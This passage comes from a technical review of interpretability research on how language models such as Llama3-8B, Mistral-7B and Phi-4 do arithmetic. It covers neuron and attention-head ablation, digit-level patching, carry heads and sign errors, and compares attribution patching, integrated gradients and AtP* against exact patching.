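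Retrieval questions had the form "Paul has 3 apples and 5 pens. How many pens does Paul have?" Their answers are also numbers, so the late layers' low share of the total effect (8.7%) is evidence that these layers do more than output numbers. But a share can be low because the effect elsewhere is large, and much of the effect on retrieval came from the token that names the object.

A comparison within layer 19 avoids this problem. Stolfo and colleagues patched each of the 4,096 numbers in the layer's output separately and listed the 400 with the largest effects. The list for sums written in digits and the list for sums written in words shared 50% of their entries. The arithmetic lists shared 22–23% with retrieval and 9–10% with factual questions, while two random lists would share 9.8%. This comparison covers only the top tenth of the numbers and ignores the size of their effects.

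### How weak neurons add up to an answer

Nikankin and colleagues extended the search from layers to single neurons in Llama3-8B. After patching whole heads and MLP layers, they scored the neurons inside the late MLP layers at the last position. About 1.5% of the neurons in each layer did most of the computation. They labelled a neuron with a simple pattern, such as a range of results, a remainder or a digit, if the prompts that activated it most strongly matched that pattern with a score above 0.6. They called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

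Faithfulness measures how much of the gap between the fully ablated model and the intact one such a set recovers. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026), which builds on this work, measures that gap with a ratio, the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token. A circuit can score high on faithfulness and still give wrong answers. Suppose the correct answer is 158, and the ratio is 1 in the full model and 0.5 in the ablated one. A circuit that gives 158 a logit of 19 and 159 a logit of 20 has a ratio of 0.95 and a faithfulness of 0.9, but it answers 159. The ratio also changes when every logit rises by the same amount, even though such a shift doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

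Accuracy after ablation is easier to interpret. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, repeated the localisation for addition in Llama3-8B. They patched each neuron in layers 16 to 31 and selected the 320 with the highest average scores. Setting all 320 to zero cut accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%. Setting 320 randomly chosen neurons to zero, in three separate draws, left it at 92.1%.

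A simple model shows how many neurons can have a large combined effect even if each has a small one. Suppose the answer is 158 and there are two groups of 100 neurons. Each neuron in the first group adds 0.05 to the logits of the numbers from 150 to 159, and each neuron in the second adds 0.05 to the logits of numbers that end in 8. Together they add 10 logits to 158, 5 each to 157 and 148, and nothing to most numbers. So 158 leads by 5 logits, and no neuron supplies more than 1% of that lead.

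Suppose we now remove neurons from the group that favours a final 8, and the rest of the model adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 logit to the lead over 157.

| Neurons removed | Average lead of 158 over 157 | Prompts on which 158 still beats 157 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | over 99.99% |
| 40 | 3 | 99.9% |
| 60 | 2 | 97.7% |
| 80 | 1 | 84% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% |

Removing the first 60 neurons hardly changes accuracy, although they supplied 3 logits of the lead. Nearly all of the fall in accuracy comes with the last 40, which supplied only 2. An answer is also easier to destroy than to keep, because the model needs both groups to produce 158 and removing either one is enough to lose it. In Llama3-8B, zeroing 320 neurons in total wiped out addition, whereas Naganna and colleagues had to keep roughly 100 to 500 neurons in every late layer to bring faithfulness on addition and subtraction close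 to that of the full model.

The real neurons show some of this division of labour. Du and colleagues ranked the 320 neurons by how much each one helped a linear classifier predict a given digit of the result. When they zeroed up to 50 of the neurons that ranked highest for, say, a final 6, accuracy fell steeply on sums ending in 6 and only mildly on other sums. Labels of the earlier kind fitted less well, with only 66 of the 320 neurons passing the 0.6 threshold for any digit of the result. This suggests that a neuron's strongest activations are a poor guide to everything it does, though it does not contradict Nikankin and colleagues, whose patterns also included operands, ranges and remainders.

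### Changing one digit of the answer

If some neurons handle only the units digit, patching them should change only that digit. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) tested this in models that write a three-digit answer as a single token. For example, patching the units neurons from a run on 261 + 512 (answer 773) into a run on 347 + 231 (answer 578) should give 573.

They chose the neurons by how well their activations distinguish pairs of digits. For the units, the pair in 347 + 231 is 7 and 1. Each neuron gets a Fisher score, the variation between pairs divided by the variation within them:

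$$F = \frac{\sum_c n_c(\mu_c-\mu)^2}{\sum_c n_c\sigma_c^2}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of prompts with digit pair $c$, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation on those prompts, and $\mu$ is its overall mean. Baeumel and colleagues used 1,000 prompts without carries, which allow 55 different pairs of units digits. A neuron that ignored the digits would score about 54/945, or 0.06. The lowest cut-off they tried was 0.4, so a neuron is unlikely to qualify because of sampling noise.

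They patched each group in 200 new pairs of sums. The table gives the average changes, in percentage points, in Llama3-8B's probabilities on addition. The fifth column is the remainder, calculated from their other figures.

| Patched group | Fall for the original answer | Rise for the predicted answer | Rise for other mixtures of the two answers | Rise for all other answers | Original answers that flipped to the predicted one |
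|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 78.9 | 30.9 | 18.2 | 29.8 | 51% |
| Tens | 57.3 | 22.8 | 8.4 | 26.1 | 33% |
| Hundreds | 77.0 | 45.6 | 6.7 | 24.8 | 68.5% |

Baeumel and colleagues' conclusion that the other digits remain largely unaffected is too generous for Llama3-8B. Between 25 and 30 points of probability went to answers containing a digit from neither sum, so the patches also did general damage. The units patch also added 10.6 points to the probability of answers in which both the units and tens digits changed.

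The groups still differ in the predicted way. Patching the units group raised the answer with a new units digit by 30.9 points and the one with a new tens digit by 0.9. Patching the tens group raised them by 0.5 and 22.8 points. Each group therefore serves as a control for the others, which helps because the study has no patches of random neurons. A control is needed because the groups together contain about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer, compared with 1.5% in the work of Nikankin and colleagues. The reported figures are probably a little high because they come from the best of seven cut-offs on the same 200 pairs.

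A patch with a weak effect can still be precise. In Llama3-70B, patching the tens group on subtraction flipped only 7.5% of answers, the lowest rate in the main experiment, and lowered the original answer's probability by only 14.8 points. But 11.3 of those points, or 76%, went to the predicted answer, compared with 40% for the tens group on addition in the smaller model.

Du and colleagues tried to change a digit of the model's answer to one they chose. To change a final 6 to a 7, for example, they zeroed the 50 neurons that ranked highest for 6 and set the 50 that ranked highest for 7 to their average activation on sums that end in 7. Across all 90 combinations of digits, this worked on 81.4% of problems. The rate was 68.1% for the tens digit and 39.0% for the hundreds digit, where they used 100 neurons instead of 50. In Llama3.2-3B, the rate for the units digit was 49.4%.

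Success rates varied widely around the average. Changing a final 8 to a 7 worked 99.9% of the time, but changing a 9 to a 4 worked only 21.9% of the time. Failures were most common when the two digits were four or five apart. A change counted as a success if the answer fit the target pattern, and Du and colleagues do not report separately how often the other digits stayed the same.

The method also corrected 213 of 388 sums in which the model had got the units digit wrong. The experimenter has to know the right digit first, so this shows that the method can control the output, not that it gives the model a way to detect its own mistakes.

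To explain why the top-ranked neurons work best, they measured how cleanly each neuron separates one digit from the rest:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\mu_{\text{signal}}-\mu_{\text{noise}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}}$$

The signal is the neuron's activation on sums with the chosen digit, and the noise is its activation on sums with any other digit. The signal-to-noise ratio is in decibels, where 0 means that the two averages are one combined standard deviation apart. The average ratio fell as lower-ranked neurons were included. Choosing neurons by this ratio gave clearly worse control than choosing them with the classifier, but much better control than choosing them at random. A neuron that looks noisy on its own can evidently still add information to the others.

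### Heads that carry the one

The digit groups do not seem to handle carries. Baeumel and colleagues patched the units group from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231, which equals 578. The patch mainly boosted 572, which has the new units digit but no carry. It boosted 582, which includes the carry, much less.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, looked for carries in attention heads. They used models that write numbers one digit at a time from the left, mainly Mistral-7B. Such a model must account for a carry before it reaches the column that produces it. In 44 + 28 = 72, the 7 depends on the carry from 4 + 8. In 445 + 357 = 802, the 8 depends on a carry from two places to the right, because 4 + 5 makes 9 and passes on the carry from 5 + 7.

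One experiment used pairs of sums that differ in one digit, which determines whether there is a carry. It measured how much patching what each head reads from that digit raised the probability of the carried first digit. When the carry came from the next place, patching the strongest of Mistral's 1,024 heads raised this probability by 0.521. When the carry came from two places away, the largest rise from any head was only 0.023.

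Next they zeroed the top two heads' attention to the digits that decide the carry. For comparison, they did the same to random heads in the same layers. These are the results for carries from the next place.

| Model | Intact accuracy | Top two heads ablated | Random heads ablated | Changed answers that had merely lost the carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 34.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |
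| Llama2-7B | 91.2% | 17.5% | 88.9% | 98.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 99.3% | 1.5% | 96.8% | 99.4% |

The last column makes this one of the clearest results in the field, because the ablated models could still add digits and nearly all their new errors were of one specific type.

The score of 0.023 is small mainly because Mistral is already poor at the task. Once a carry has to travel more than one place, the model can hardly distinguish sums with a carry from similar sums without one. Over four places, its accuracy was 30.0% before ablation, 24.5% after ablating the top heads and 29.5% after ablating random heads. Gemma-7B handles such sums better, with an accuracy of 80.6%, and ablation lowered that by 31 points. Rounding is an unlikely cause of Mistral's small score, and the result did not depend on the exact format. When Wang and colleagues padded the numbers with extra digits, the top two heads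 stayed the same and the largest effect stayed between 0.021 and 0.023.

In their best-known experiment, Wang and colleagues adjusted the heads' attention during the calculation. When a carry was due, they added 0.6 to the relevant heads' attention to the digit that caused it. When none was due, they removed the attention to the next digits. Accuracy on 9,000 sums of two 20-digit numbers rose from 2.98% to 38.21%.

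This is good evidence that the heads can deliver a carry, but an outside program, rather than Mistral, read the operands, decided whether each place needed a carry and adjusted the heads accordingly. The gain is therefore weak evidence of how well the model could do long addition unaided. Even with this help, accuracy on 60-digit numbers was only 0.22%. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the remaining errors to misalignment, where the model adds digits from different places.

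### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

Nearly all these experiments used bare sums or short questions. Naganna and colleagues tested whether the same neurons are also used for word problems and short Python programs. They ranked the late MLP neurons of Llama3-8B separately for each format on 100 prompts that the model answers correctly, then tested the neurons common to all three lists on 100 other prompts. Keeping only the shared neurons in the late MLP layers preserved far more of the answer's logit than keeping the same number of random ones. Ablating the shared neurons did rapid damage, while ablating random ones did little.

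Attribution patching first picked 2,000 candidate neurons per layer, and exact patching then reordered them. The first stage ranked neurons by their mean effect plus one standard deviation, which was meant to favour high and consistent effects. But adding the standard deviation rewards inconsistency. A neuron with a mean effect of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would rank above one with a steady effect of 0.3. The second stage uses average effects, so it can demote the erratic neuron, but it cannot recover a steady one that the first stage excluded.

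They then took problems that the model solves in one format but gets wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failures on addition and subtraction, and 80–85% on multiplication. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than Naganna and colleagues' conclusion that the failures come from different activation states of one shared circuit. These neurons act late in the network, after the answer has begun to form, so activations from a correct run on the same operands already contain the answer. Copying them into a failed run shows that the last stage can use that answer in another format, but not what went wrong earlier, when the model may have misread an operand or moved it by a different route. The reduced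 attention route that Mamidanna and colleagues found for bare sums failed on word problems and code, which is consistent with separate routes to a common last stage.

The shared neurons' roles differ somewhat across the three formats. On average, only 30.6% of these neurons received the same set of pattern labels in all three, although the sets overlapped well between pairs of formats, with an average Jaccard index of 0.75.

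### Effect sizes side by side

| Study | Intervention | Effect | Control | Different prompts for selection and testing? | Did answers change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues | Patch each layer in GPT-J | Late MLP layers have 40.2% of the log indirect effect | Same answer (4.4%), retrieval (8.7%), facts (4.2%) | No, they score every layer on one set | Yes, but the main measure is probability |
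| Du and colleagues | Zero 320 neurons in Llama3-8B | Accuracy falls from 92.0% to 0.3% | 320 random neurons, three draws (92.1%) | They describe no split for this test | Yes |
| Du and colleagues | Zero 50 neurons and reset 50 others | 81.4% of units digits change to the target | Other ways of ranking the neurons | Split for training the classifier only | Yes, to a chosen digit |
| Baeumel and colleagues | Patch one digit group in Llama3-8B, on addition | 33–68.5% of answers flip to the predicted one | The other two digit groups | Yes, except for the choice of cut-off | Yes, to a predicted number |
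| Wang and colleagues | Ablate two heads in Mistral-7B | Accuracy on simple carries falls from 99.2% to 34.8% | Random heads in the same layers (97.0%) | They generate new problems but describe no formal split | Yes, nearly always by losing the carry |
| Wang and colleagues | Steer attention with known carries | Accuracy on 20-digit sums rises from 2.98% to 38.21% | The same model without steering | As above | Yes, to the right answer |
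| Naganna and colleagues | Copy shared neurons between formats | Over 97% of failures on addition and subtraction corrected | Equally many random neurons (near zero) | Yes | Yes, to the right answer |

These effects cannot be converted to a common scale. A share of summed logarithms, a drop in accuracy and a flip rate measure different things, and the interventions range from two heads to a large part of every late MLP layer.

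The sixth column matters more than the size of the effect, because a fall in accuracy has many possible causes. Zeroing 320 neurons could reduce accuracy to 0.3% either by destroying the calculation or by leaving it intact but stopping the model from writing numbers.

Getting the predicted wrong answer rules out most of these causes. If a patch to the units group only scrambled the units digit, the new digit would match the predicted one about once in nine times, or in about 22 of 200 pairs, give or take 4. Damage that spread over the whole number would produce even fewer matches. Baeumel and colleagues found 102. The carry experiment tested the same kind of prediction with an ablation. If the heads deliver carries, removing those heads should make a digit exactly one too low, and about 98% of the changed answers had this error.

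Stolfo and colleagues ran an early version of this test. When they patched from a question with the same answer, patching layers 19 and 20 was most likely to correct a wrong answer, while patching layers 14 to 17 was more likely to make a right answer wrong. If the late layers only processed numbers in general, we would not expect patching them to improve the answer.

Even a patch that changes 578 to 573, exactly as predicted, shows only that the patched neurons carry the source's units digit at that point in the network. They may have calculated the digit or received it from an earlier layer, since a patched activation includes the effects of everything before it.

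### Components below the cut-off

These studies provide much more evidence about high-scoring components than about the rest. Layers 16 to 31 of Llama3-8B contain 229,376 MLP neurons. If Du and colleagues drew their random control sets from those layers, a set of 320 would include, on average, less than half a neuron from the top 320 and very few of those ranked just below. The model's 92.1% accuracy after ablating a random set shows that a typical neuron is dispensable, but the neurons ranked 321 to 3,000 could still matter a great deal as a group. Ablating them in bands, such as 321 to 640, would test this.

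Experiments that keep only a selected set of neurons come closer to testing the joint contribution of the low scorers. Naganna and colleagues kept a few hundred neurons per layer and replaced the others with their means, which removed the input-dependent part of thousands of low scorers at once. Faithfulness on addition and subtraction stayed high, which is evidence against a large joint contribution from those neurons. This evidence applies only to the late MLP layers, because attention and the earlier layers stayed intact, and the faithfulness measure can fail to detect a loss that changes 158 to 159. Mean replacement also preserves any constant boost that the low scorers give to numbers in general.

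The same result can occur when neurons are redundant. If two neurons can replace each other and the ranking drops only one, the other still supplies the answer, so the set looks complete.

Choosing a cut-off is another problem. In *Memory or Reasoning?*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied expressions with two or more operations, such as 3 + (6 - 2), in Qwen2.5-14B. They estimated effects from gradients and measured them by KL divergence, which is zero when a patch leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They counted heads with scores above 0.00001 as important. Between two equally likely answers, a divergence of that size corresponds to a shift of about 0.009 logits, less than a tenth of a bf16 step for logits between 16 and 32. Averaging over many prompts may still measure such an effect reliably, but separating important heads from idle ones with a threshold so close to zero requires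 a check in fp32 and a set of null scores.

Their knockout experiment is more convincing because it compares two groups of 16 heads. The first group feeds the MLP layer where intermediate results appear, and the second feeds a later layer where the final result appears. On expressions of the form (a - b) + (c - d), a decoding method could read the final result from the intact model 81% of the time. Knocking out the second group cut this to 26% but left the intermediate results as readable as before. Knocking out the first group made the final result and both intermediate results harder to read. The experiment tested only the top heads of each group, so it is not evidence that heads just above the threshold have a causal effect.

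None of the five studies in the table compares the scores of individual low-ranked components with the variation that rounding or a different sample of prompts would produce. This hardly affects their main claims, but it matters to anyone who interprets a score near the bottom of the full ranking as a small contribution, or as proof of no contribution.

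## Scores read from outputs and gradients compared with removal

A large model has too many neurons and connections for anyone to remove each one on every prompt. Most of the low scores in a full ranking therefore come from a method that takes less compute, such as direct logit attribution or a gradient. Either method can give a badly wrong score for a single component.

### Why a direct score and an ablation disagree

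Ablating a component removes its direct contribution and also changes the contributions of later components. If the scale of the final normalisation stays fixed, zero ablation gives

$$\mathrm{Ablation}(c) = \mathrm{DLA}(c) + \sum_{c' \text{ after } c}\big[\mathrm{DLA}(c') - \mathrm{DLA}_{\text{abl}}(c')\big]$$

where $\mathrm{DLA}_{\text{abl}}(c')$ is what the later component $c'$ contributes once $c$ is gone.

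Suppose a head directly adds 3 logits to 158's lead. If later layers subtract 2.5 in response to the head and stop doing so when it is removed, the ablation score is only 0.5. A head that only copies an operand can have a direct score of 0 and an ablation score of 4, if the later MLP layers contribute 4 fewer logits without the operand.

If no later component depends on the head's output, both scores are 3, but removing 3 logits from a lead of 10 still does not change the answer.

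### Where five models write a plus or minus sign

Agarwal and colleagues studied sign errors by running direct attribution, ablation and steering on the same cases. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a minus instead of a plus when expanding a 4×4 determinant and gave 323 instead of 83. The researchers also included correct solutions for comparison. They chose layers using a discovery batch of 1,000 cases and used 2,253 new cases as the held-out batch.

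They replayed each case's solution up to the token before the sign and measured the sign's lead, which is the written sign's logit minus that of the opposite sign. To see where the lead arises, they used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after every layer. Depending on the model, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network for 72–97% of the determinant errors and 70–100% of the integration errors.

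These percentages exclude cases where the final lead was below 2 logits, which removed 377 of the 1,080 determinant errors. Some of the excluded cases are puzzling because the models originally picked the highest-scoring token each time, so a replay should favour the written sign. In Gemma-3-27B, it did so for only 66 of the 126 held-out determinant errors. Rounding, or a mismatch between the tokens written and the tokens measured, could explain this, but the paper does not identify the cause.

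The study also tested five models on 48 plain subtractions, such as 476 - 675. The models wrote the right sign in 237 of 240 answers. In four of them, the lead always peaked in the last quarter of the layers. In Gemma, it peaked there in 22 cases and at layer 5 in 25 others.

The subtractions also show that an early reading can mislead. Before any layer had run, Qwen's stream favoured a minus sign in all 48 problems, by 2.89 logits on average, although 23 of the answers were positive. Agarwal and colleagues traced this kind of bias to the embedding of the last token before the sign. On determinants, that token is usually a closing bracket, and its embedding alone favours minus by 4.87 logits. The middle layers remove the bias, and the late layers then determine the sign.

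Some of the late MLP layers with the highest direct scores, such as layer 75 in Qwen, push towards a minus sign whatever the model is writing. Others, such as layer 79 in Llama-3.3-70B, add to whichever sign is already ahead. A layer that does this can have a high direct score without determining the sign. On held-out integration errors, ablating five such late layers together lowered Llama's average lead from 14.61 to 7.52 logits, but changed the sign in only 1 of 21 cases.

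### The head with the highest direct score

Attention head 33 in layer 36 of Phi-4 (L36H33) had the highest direct score of any head or MLP layer in the discovery batch. It added 2.89 logits to the wrong sign on determinants and 3.99 on integration. When Agarwal and colleagues set its output to zero, the wrong sign's lead fell by only 0.46 and 0.23. On a rerun, the changes were close to zero, at +0.01 and -0.04.

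The paper concludes that direct attribution overstated the head, which is plausible, but the rerun weakens the evidence. By the formula above, later components would have to offset 2.90 of 2.89 logits on one task and 3.95 of 3.99 on the other. Such close cancellation on two tasks would be a remarkable coincidence, whereas code that failed to remove the head would produce the same result. The paper does not explain why the two runs differ, and nobody tested the head on held-out cases.

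Another result suggests that attention does matter in Phi-4. Subtracting the sign direction at two MLP layers lowered the lead on held-out determinant errors by about 2.7 logits per unit of dose. Combining a single dose with zeroing the attention that favours the written sign lowered it by 6.7 logits, which leaves roughly 4 logits attributable to attention. A simple check would be to confirm that L36H33's direct contribution is zero when recomputed in the ablated run.

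Two heads in layer 60 of Gemma show the opposite mismatch: their direct scores were almost zero, but ablating them changed the lead. On integration errors in the discovery batch, ablating one lowered the lead by 1.01 logits and ablating the other raised it by 1.36. On held-out cases, the changes shrank to -0.45 and +0.51. These heads must act through later layers. The discovery-batch changes also contradict the claim in the paper's summary that no single head in either batch moved the lead by more than 0.46.

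The evidence that no single head carries the sign is limited, because the single-head tests covered only 5 to 12 heads per model. Most of those heads were picked by direct attribution, which cannot detect a head that works indirectly.

### Ablation and steering in the same layers

The table gives the results for determinants. The ablation columns show how far, in logits, the written sign's lead fell on held-out errors. The steering columns combine both batches and show how many minus signs changed when Agarwal and colleagues subtracted three times the sign component at two layers.

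| Model | Strongest single layer ablated | Five chosen layers ablated | Five random layers ablated (average) | Wrong minus signs changed by steering | Correct minus signs changed by steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.52 | 1.24 | -0.49 | 33 of 84 | 74 of 126 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.79 | 4.25 | 0.67 | 42 of 121 | 131 of 138 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 62 of 185 | 92 of 147 |
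| Phi-4 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 2.70 | 6 of 173 | 2 of 176 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.46 | 2.52 | 0.42 | 11 of 39 | 66 of 159 |

In Llama and Qwen, ablating the chosen layers did more damage than ablating any of 40 random sets. Agarwal and colleagues interpret a strong joint effect from individually weak layers as a sign of redundancy. In Llama, adding the single-layer effects explains most of the joint effect, since the two strongest layers alone account for 1.79 + 1.39 = 3.18 of the 4.25 logits. In Qwen, the five single-layer effects add up to at most 2.14 logits, so the joint effect exceeds their sum by at least 0.38.

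In Phi-4, ablating random layers had a far larger effect than ablating the chosen ones. The replacement value, which the paper describes in two ways, may be part of the reason. In one appendix, the ablation replaces a layer's output with its mean, and in another, it removes only the part along the sign direction.

Results from Phi-4's layer 39 suggest that the small ablation effect came from using the mean. This is the last layer, so no later layer can offset its removal. It added 1.16 logits to the written sign, and subtracting three times its component along the sign direction lowered the lead by 3.55, or 1.18 per unit. Replacing its output with the mean lowered the lead by only 0.17. This would happen if the layer pushes towards minus by a similar amount in most cases, because the mean keeps that push. In a follow-up, mean-ablating the 15 highest-scoring MLP layers lowered Phi-4's lead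 by only 1.34 logits, which may understate their effect for the same reason.

The steering results are counts, so they do not depend on a mean. Steering along a random direction of the same size changed 1 of 923 wrong minus signs, so the effect is specific to the sign direction. But steering along the sign direction also changed almost every correct minus sign in Llama, so the direction represents minus signs in general rather than mistakes. In Mistral, steering also changed 42 of 53 correct plus signs.

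### The checks that failed

Agarwal and colleagues fixed six predictions per model, most with pass marks, before scoring the held-out data. Of the 29 predictions with a verdict, 23 passed and the following six failed.

| Model | Prediction | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | The lead peaks at layer 55 or later | At least 50% of errors on each task | 42.9% and 39.7% |
| Gemma | Layers 55 and 58 add to the written sign | Both above zero | 0.91 and -0.35 |
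| Gemma | Minus cases project lower on the sign direction than plus cases | At the chosen layers | Reversed at layers 58 and 60 |
| Gemma | Joint ablation lowers the lead | By 1.5 logits, with 30% of cases beating random sets | 1.24 logits and 26.2% |
| Mistral | The lead peaks at layer 30 or later on integration | At least 60% of errors | 55.7% |
| Qwen | Minus cases project lower on the sign direction than plus cases | At layers 75 and 78 | Reversed |

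The two reversals may come from how the predictions were worded. The sign direction is the unembedding vector for minus with the vector for plus subtracted from it, so minus cases should project higher on it, as they did in Llama and Mistral.

The passes also need careful interpretation. One of the 23 was an exploratory steering test in Llama that Agarwal and colleagues added later. Phi-4 passed by not responding, as they had predicted, but they made that prediction after seeing the same result in the discovery batch. For Gemma, they preregistered layers 55 and 58, but the main steering results use 58 and 60. They write in the main text that this pair came from discovery data, but in an appendix that held-out data pointed to it. Gemma's steering results are therefore not a clean held-out test.

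Agarwal and colleagues suggest that layers with a fixed push towards minus are easier to steer than layers that amplify the current sign. Their data do not support this, because steering changed 21 of 26 wrong minus signs on integration in Llama, their clearest amplifier. They measured a single token in a replayed solution and could not score freely written solutions at scale. The study therefore shows which layers write a sign, but not how a model determines the correct one.

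### Attribution patching as a straight-line estimate

Unlike direct attribution, a gradient includes a component's effects through later layers. Let $a$ be a component's output on the original prompt, $a'$ its output on the contrast prompt, and $g(v)$ the logit difference when a researcher forces the output to be $v$. Exact patching measures $g(a) - g(a')$. A Taylor expansion around $a$ gives

$$g(a') = g(a) + (a'-a)\cdot\nabla g(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(a'-a)^{\top}H(a'-a) + \dots$$

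where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term:

$$\mathrm{Patch}(c) \approx (a-a')\cdot\nabla g(a)$$

Two forward passes give $a$ and $a'$ for every component, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that exact patching would need a separate run for each combination of neuron and position, which comes to 2.7 billion runs for the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt.

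The estimate is exact if $g$ is a straight line between $a$ and $a'$. It can be far off if $g$ is flat near $a$ and steep further away, as when a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token. (In bf16, gradients have rounding errors as well.)

Suppose a head copies the 68 to the "=" position. Its attention weight on the 68 is $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the score of that token relative to the others, and the head contributes $6\sigma(s)$ logits to the lead of 158. On the original prompt $s = 8$, so the weight is 0.9997. Patching in a query vector from the contrast prompt lowers $s$ to -2 and the weight to 0.119. The true effect is

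$$6\,(0.9997 - 0.1192) = 5.28 \text{ logits}$$

The gradient at $s = 8$ is $6\,\sigma(8)\,(1-\sigma(8)) = 0.0020$. Multiplying it by the change of 10 in the score gives an estimate of 0.02 logits, about 260 times too small. A researcher relying on this estimate would rank the head among the idle ones.

| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Exact patching | 5.28 |
| Gradient at the original prompt | 0.02 |
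| Gradient at the contrast prompt | 6.30 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 4.51 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 4.93 |
| Recomputing the attention weight first | 5.28 |

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method behind EAP-IG, average the gradient over $m$ points between the two prompts. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, write the score as

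$$\big(h(b)-h(s)\big)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial H}\bigg|_{x = x^{(i)}}, \qquad x^{(i)} = \tfrac{i}{m}\,b + \big(1-\tfrac{i}{m}\big)\,s$$

where $b$ and $s$ are the two prompts, $h$ is the component's output on each, and $\ell$ is the logit difference. In the example above, the points between the prompts include the steep part of the curve, so ten steps recover 93% of the effect. More steps would bring the estimate as close to 5.28 as desired.

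With several components, integrated gradients are no longer guaranteed to match exact patching, because moving the whole prompt changes all the components together. Suppose that either of two components can supply the same 6 logits. Exact patching gives each a score of 0, because the other still supplies them. If their joint contribution is $6\,(1-(1-p)(1-q))$, and $p$ and $q$ rise together from 0 to 1 along the path, integrated gradients give each component 3, which may be the more useful score.

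Integrated gradients did well on arithmetic in the MIB benchmark. This shows that the method selects a good set of components, but not that each component's score equals that component's exact effect.

Arora and colleagues use gradient descent to learn an ordering of components in which the top ones preserve the model's behaviour at any circuit size. Across that benchmark's tasks, their method beat every method they compared it with, including exact patching of single components, so the exact effect of each component alone is not the best guide to which components work well as a set. Their average leaderboard score was 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry, but leaving out components that oppose the answer raises the score. A circuit that matched the full model would score about 1, so these circuits must often have a larger logit difference than the full model.

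### The two corrections in AtP*

Kramár and colleagues address saturated attention by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the computation after them. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In the example, the weight falls by 0.8805 and the gradient with respect to the weight is 6, so the estimate is 5.28. The estimate is exact only because the rest of the example is linear.

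Their other correction deals with direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron adds 3 logits directly and removes 2.7 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.3. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate becomes 3 - 2.97 = 0.03, a tenth of the true effect.

The correction, called GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocks the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute estimates. In a 40-layer model, blocking the later layer gives 3 and blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0. The other 38 passes give 0.03 each, so the score is

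$$\frac{3 + 0 + 38\times 0.03}{39} \approx 0.11$$

That is still too low, but it moves the neuron up the ranking. GradDrop can also raise the score of a component whose total effect is close to zero, so the researcher still has to measure that effect exactly.

AtP* combines both corrections. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, using prompts that involved names, countries, or the choice between "a" and "an", and a random piece of text, but no arithmetic. They judged each method by how many runs it took to find and confirm the components with the largest exact effects. Plain attribution patching beat the gradient-free alternatives, but it gave low ranks to many queries and keys with large effects. The attention correction fixed most of these, and GradDrop corrected the most serious misses among neurons. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over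 many prompts, because the cancellation varied from prompt to prompt.

### Large weights with no useful effect

Reading scores from the weights themselves also takes little compute. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested such scores in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and code. They rewrote the model as about 331 million "virtual weights", each giving the direct effect of one interpretable unit, such as a token or a learned feature, on another.

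They measured how much each weight changes the model's predictions (its effectiveness) and, for some of the weights, whether removing it raises or lowers the loss (its helpfulness). The largest weight from the token "IN" to any output token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model counteract this weight, so it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Qwen's bracket token is a similar case, where a large direct effect disappears before the output.

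Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, and effectiveness was a better guide than size to which weights could be removed. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 1%. Removing the least effective 85% raised the loss by 0.07 nats. Removing the smallest weights instead did more damage at every level of pruning.

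Average loss can rise only slightly even when loss on a rare task rises a lot. If one token in a thousand belonged to a sum and its loss rose by 5 nats, the average would rise by only 0.005, which is within the 0.01 limit even though the model would have lost its ability to do arithmetic.

Measuring helpfulness for every weight would have taken too much computation, so Turner and colleagues measured it for a random sample of 7,765. Of these, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness, though not all were statistically distinguishable from zero. Keeping the most helpful 2.4% of all weights would preserve an estimated 90% of the total helpfulness, and keeping the top 13.6% would preserve an estimated 99%. The low-scoring weights are therefore mostly unimportant individually, but a long tail of them still helps.

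### Screening with cheap scores

Researchers often reply that scores that take little compute only serve to choose candidates for exact tests. Kramár and colleagues recommend this use, and exact patching does expose false positives. But it misses false negatives, because researchers never test the components that the scores ruled out.

How many false negatives are acceptable depends on the claim. If the goal is only to identify some important neurons, a study can miss half of them and still be right about the others. A study that claims to list nearly all of them needs a false-negative rate of perhaps 5% or lower. A claim that low-scoring neurons have no effect is wrong if even one of them has a large effect. False negatives are avoidable for attention heads, because patching all 1,024 heads of Llama3-8B on 100 short sums takes only about 100,000 runs.

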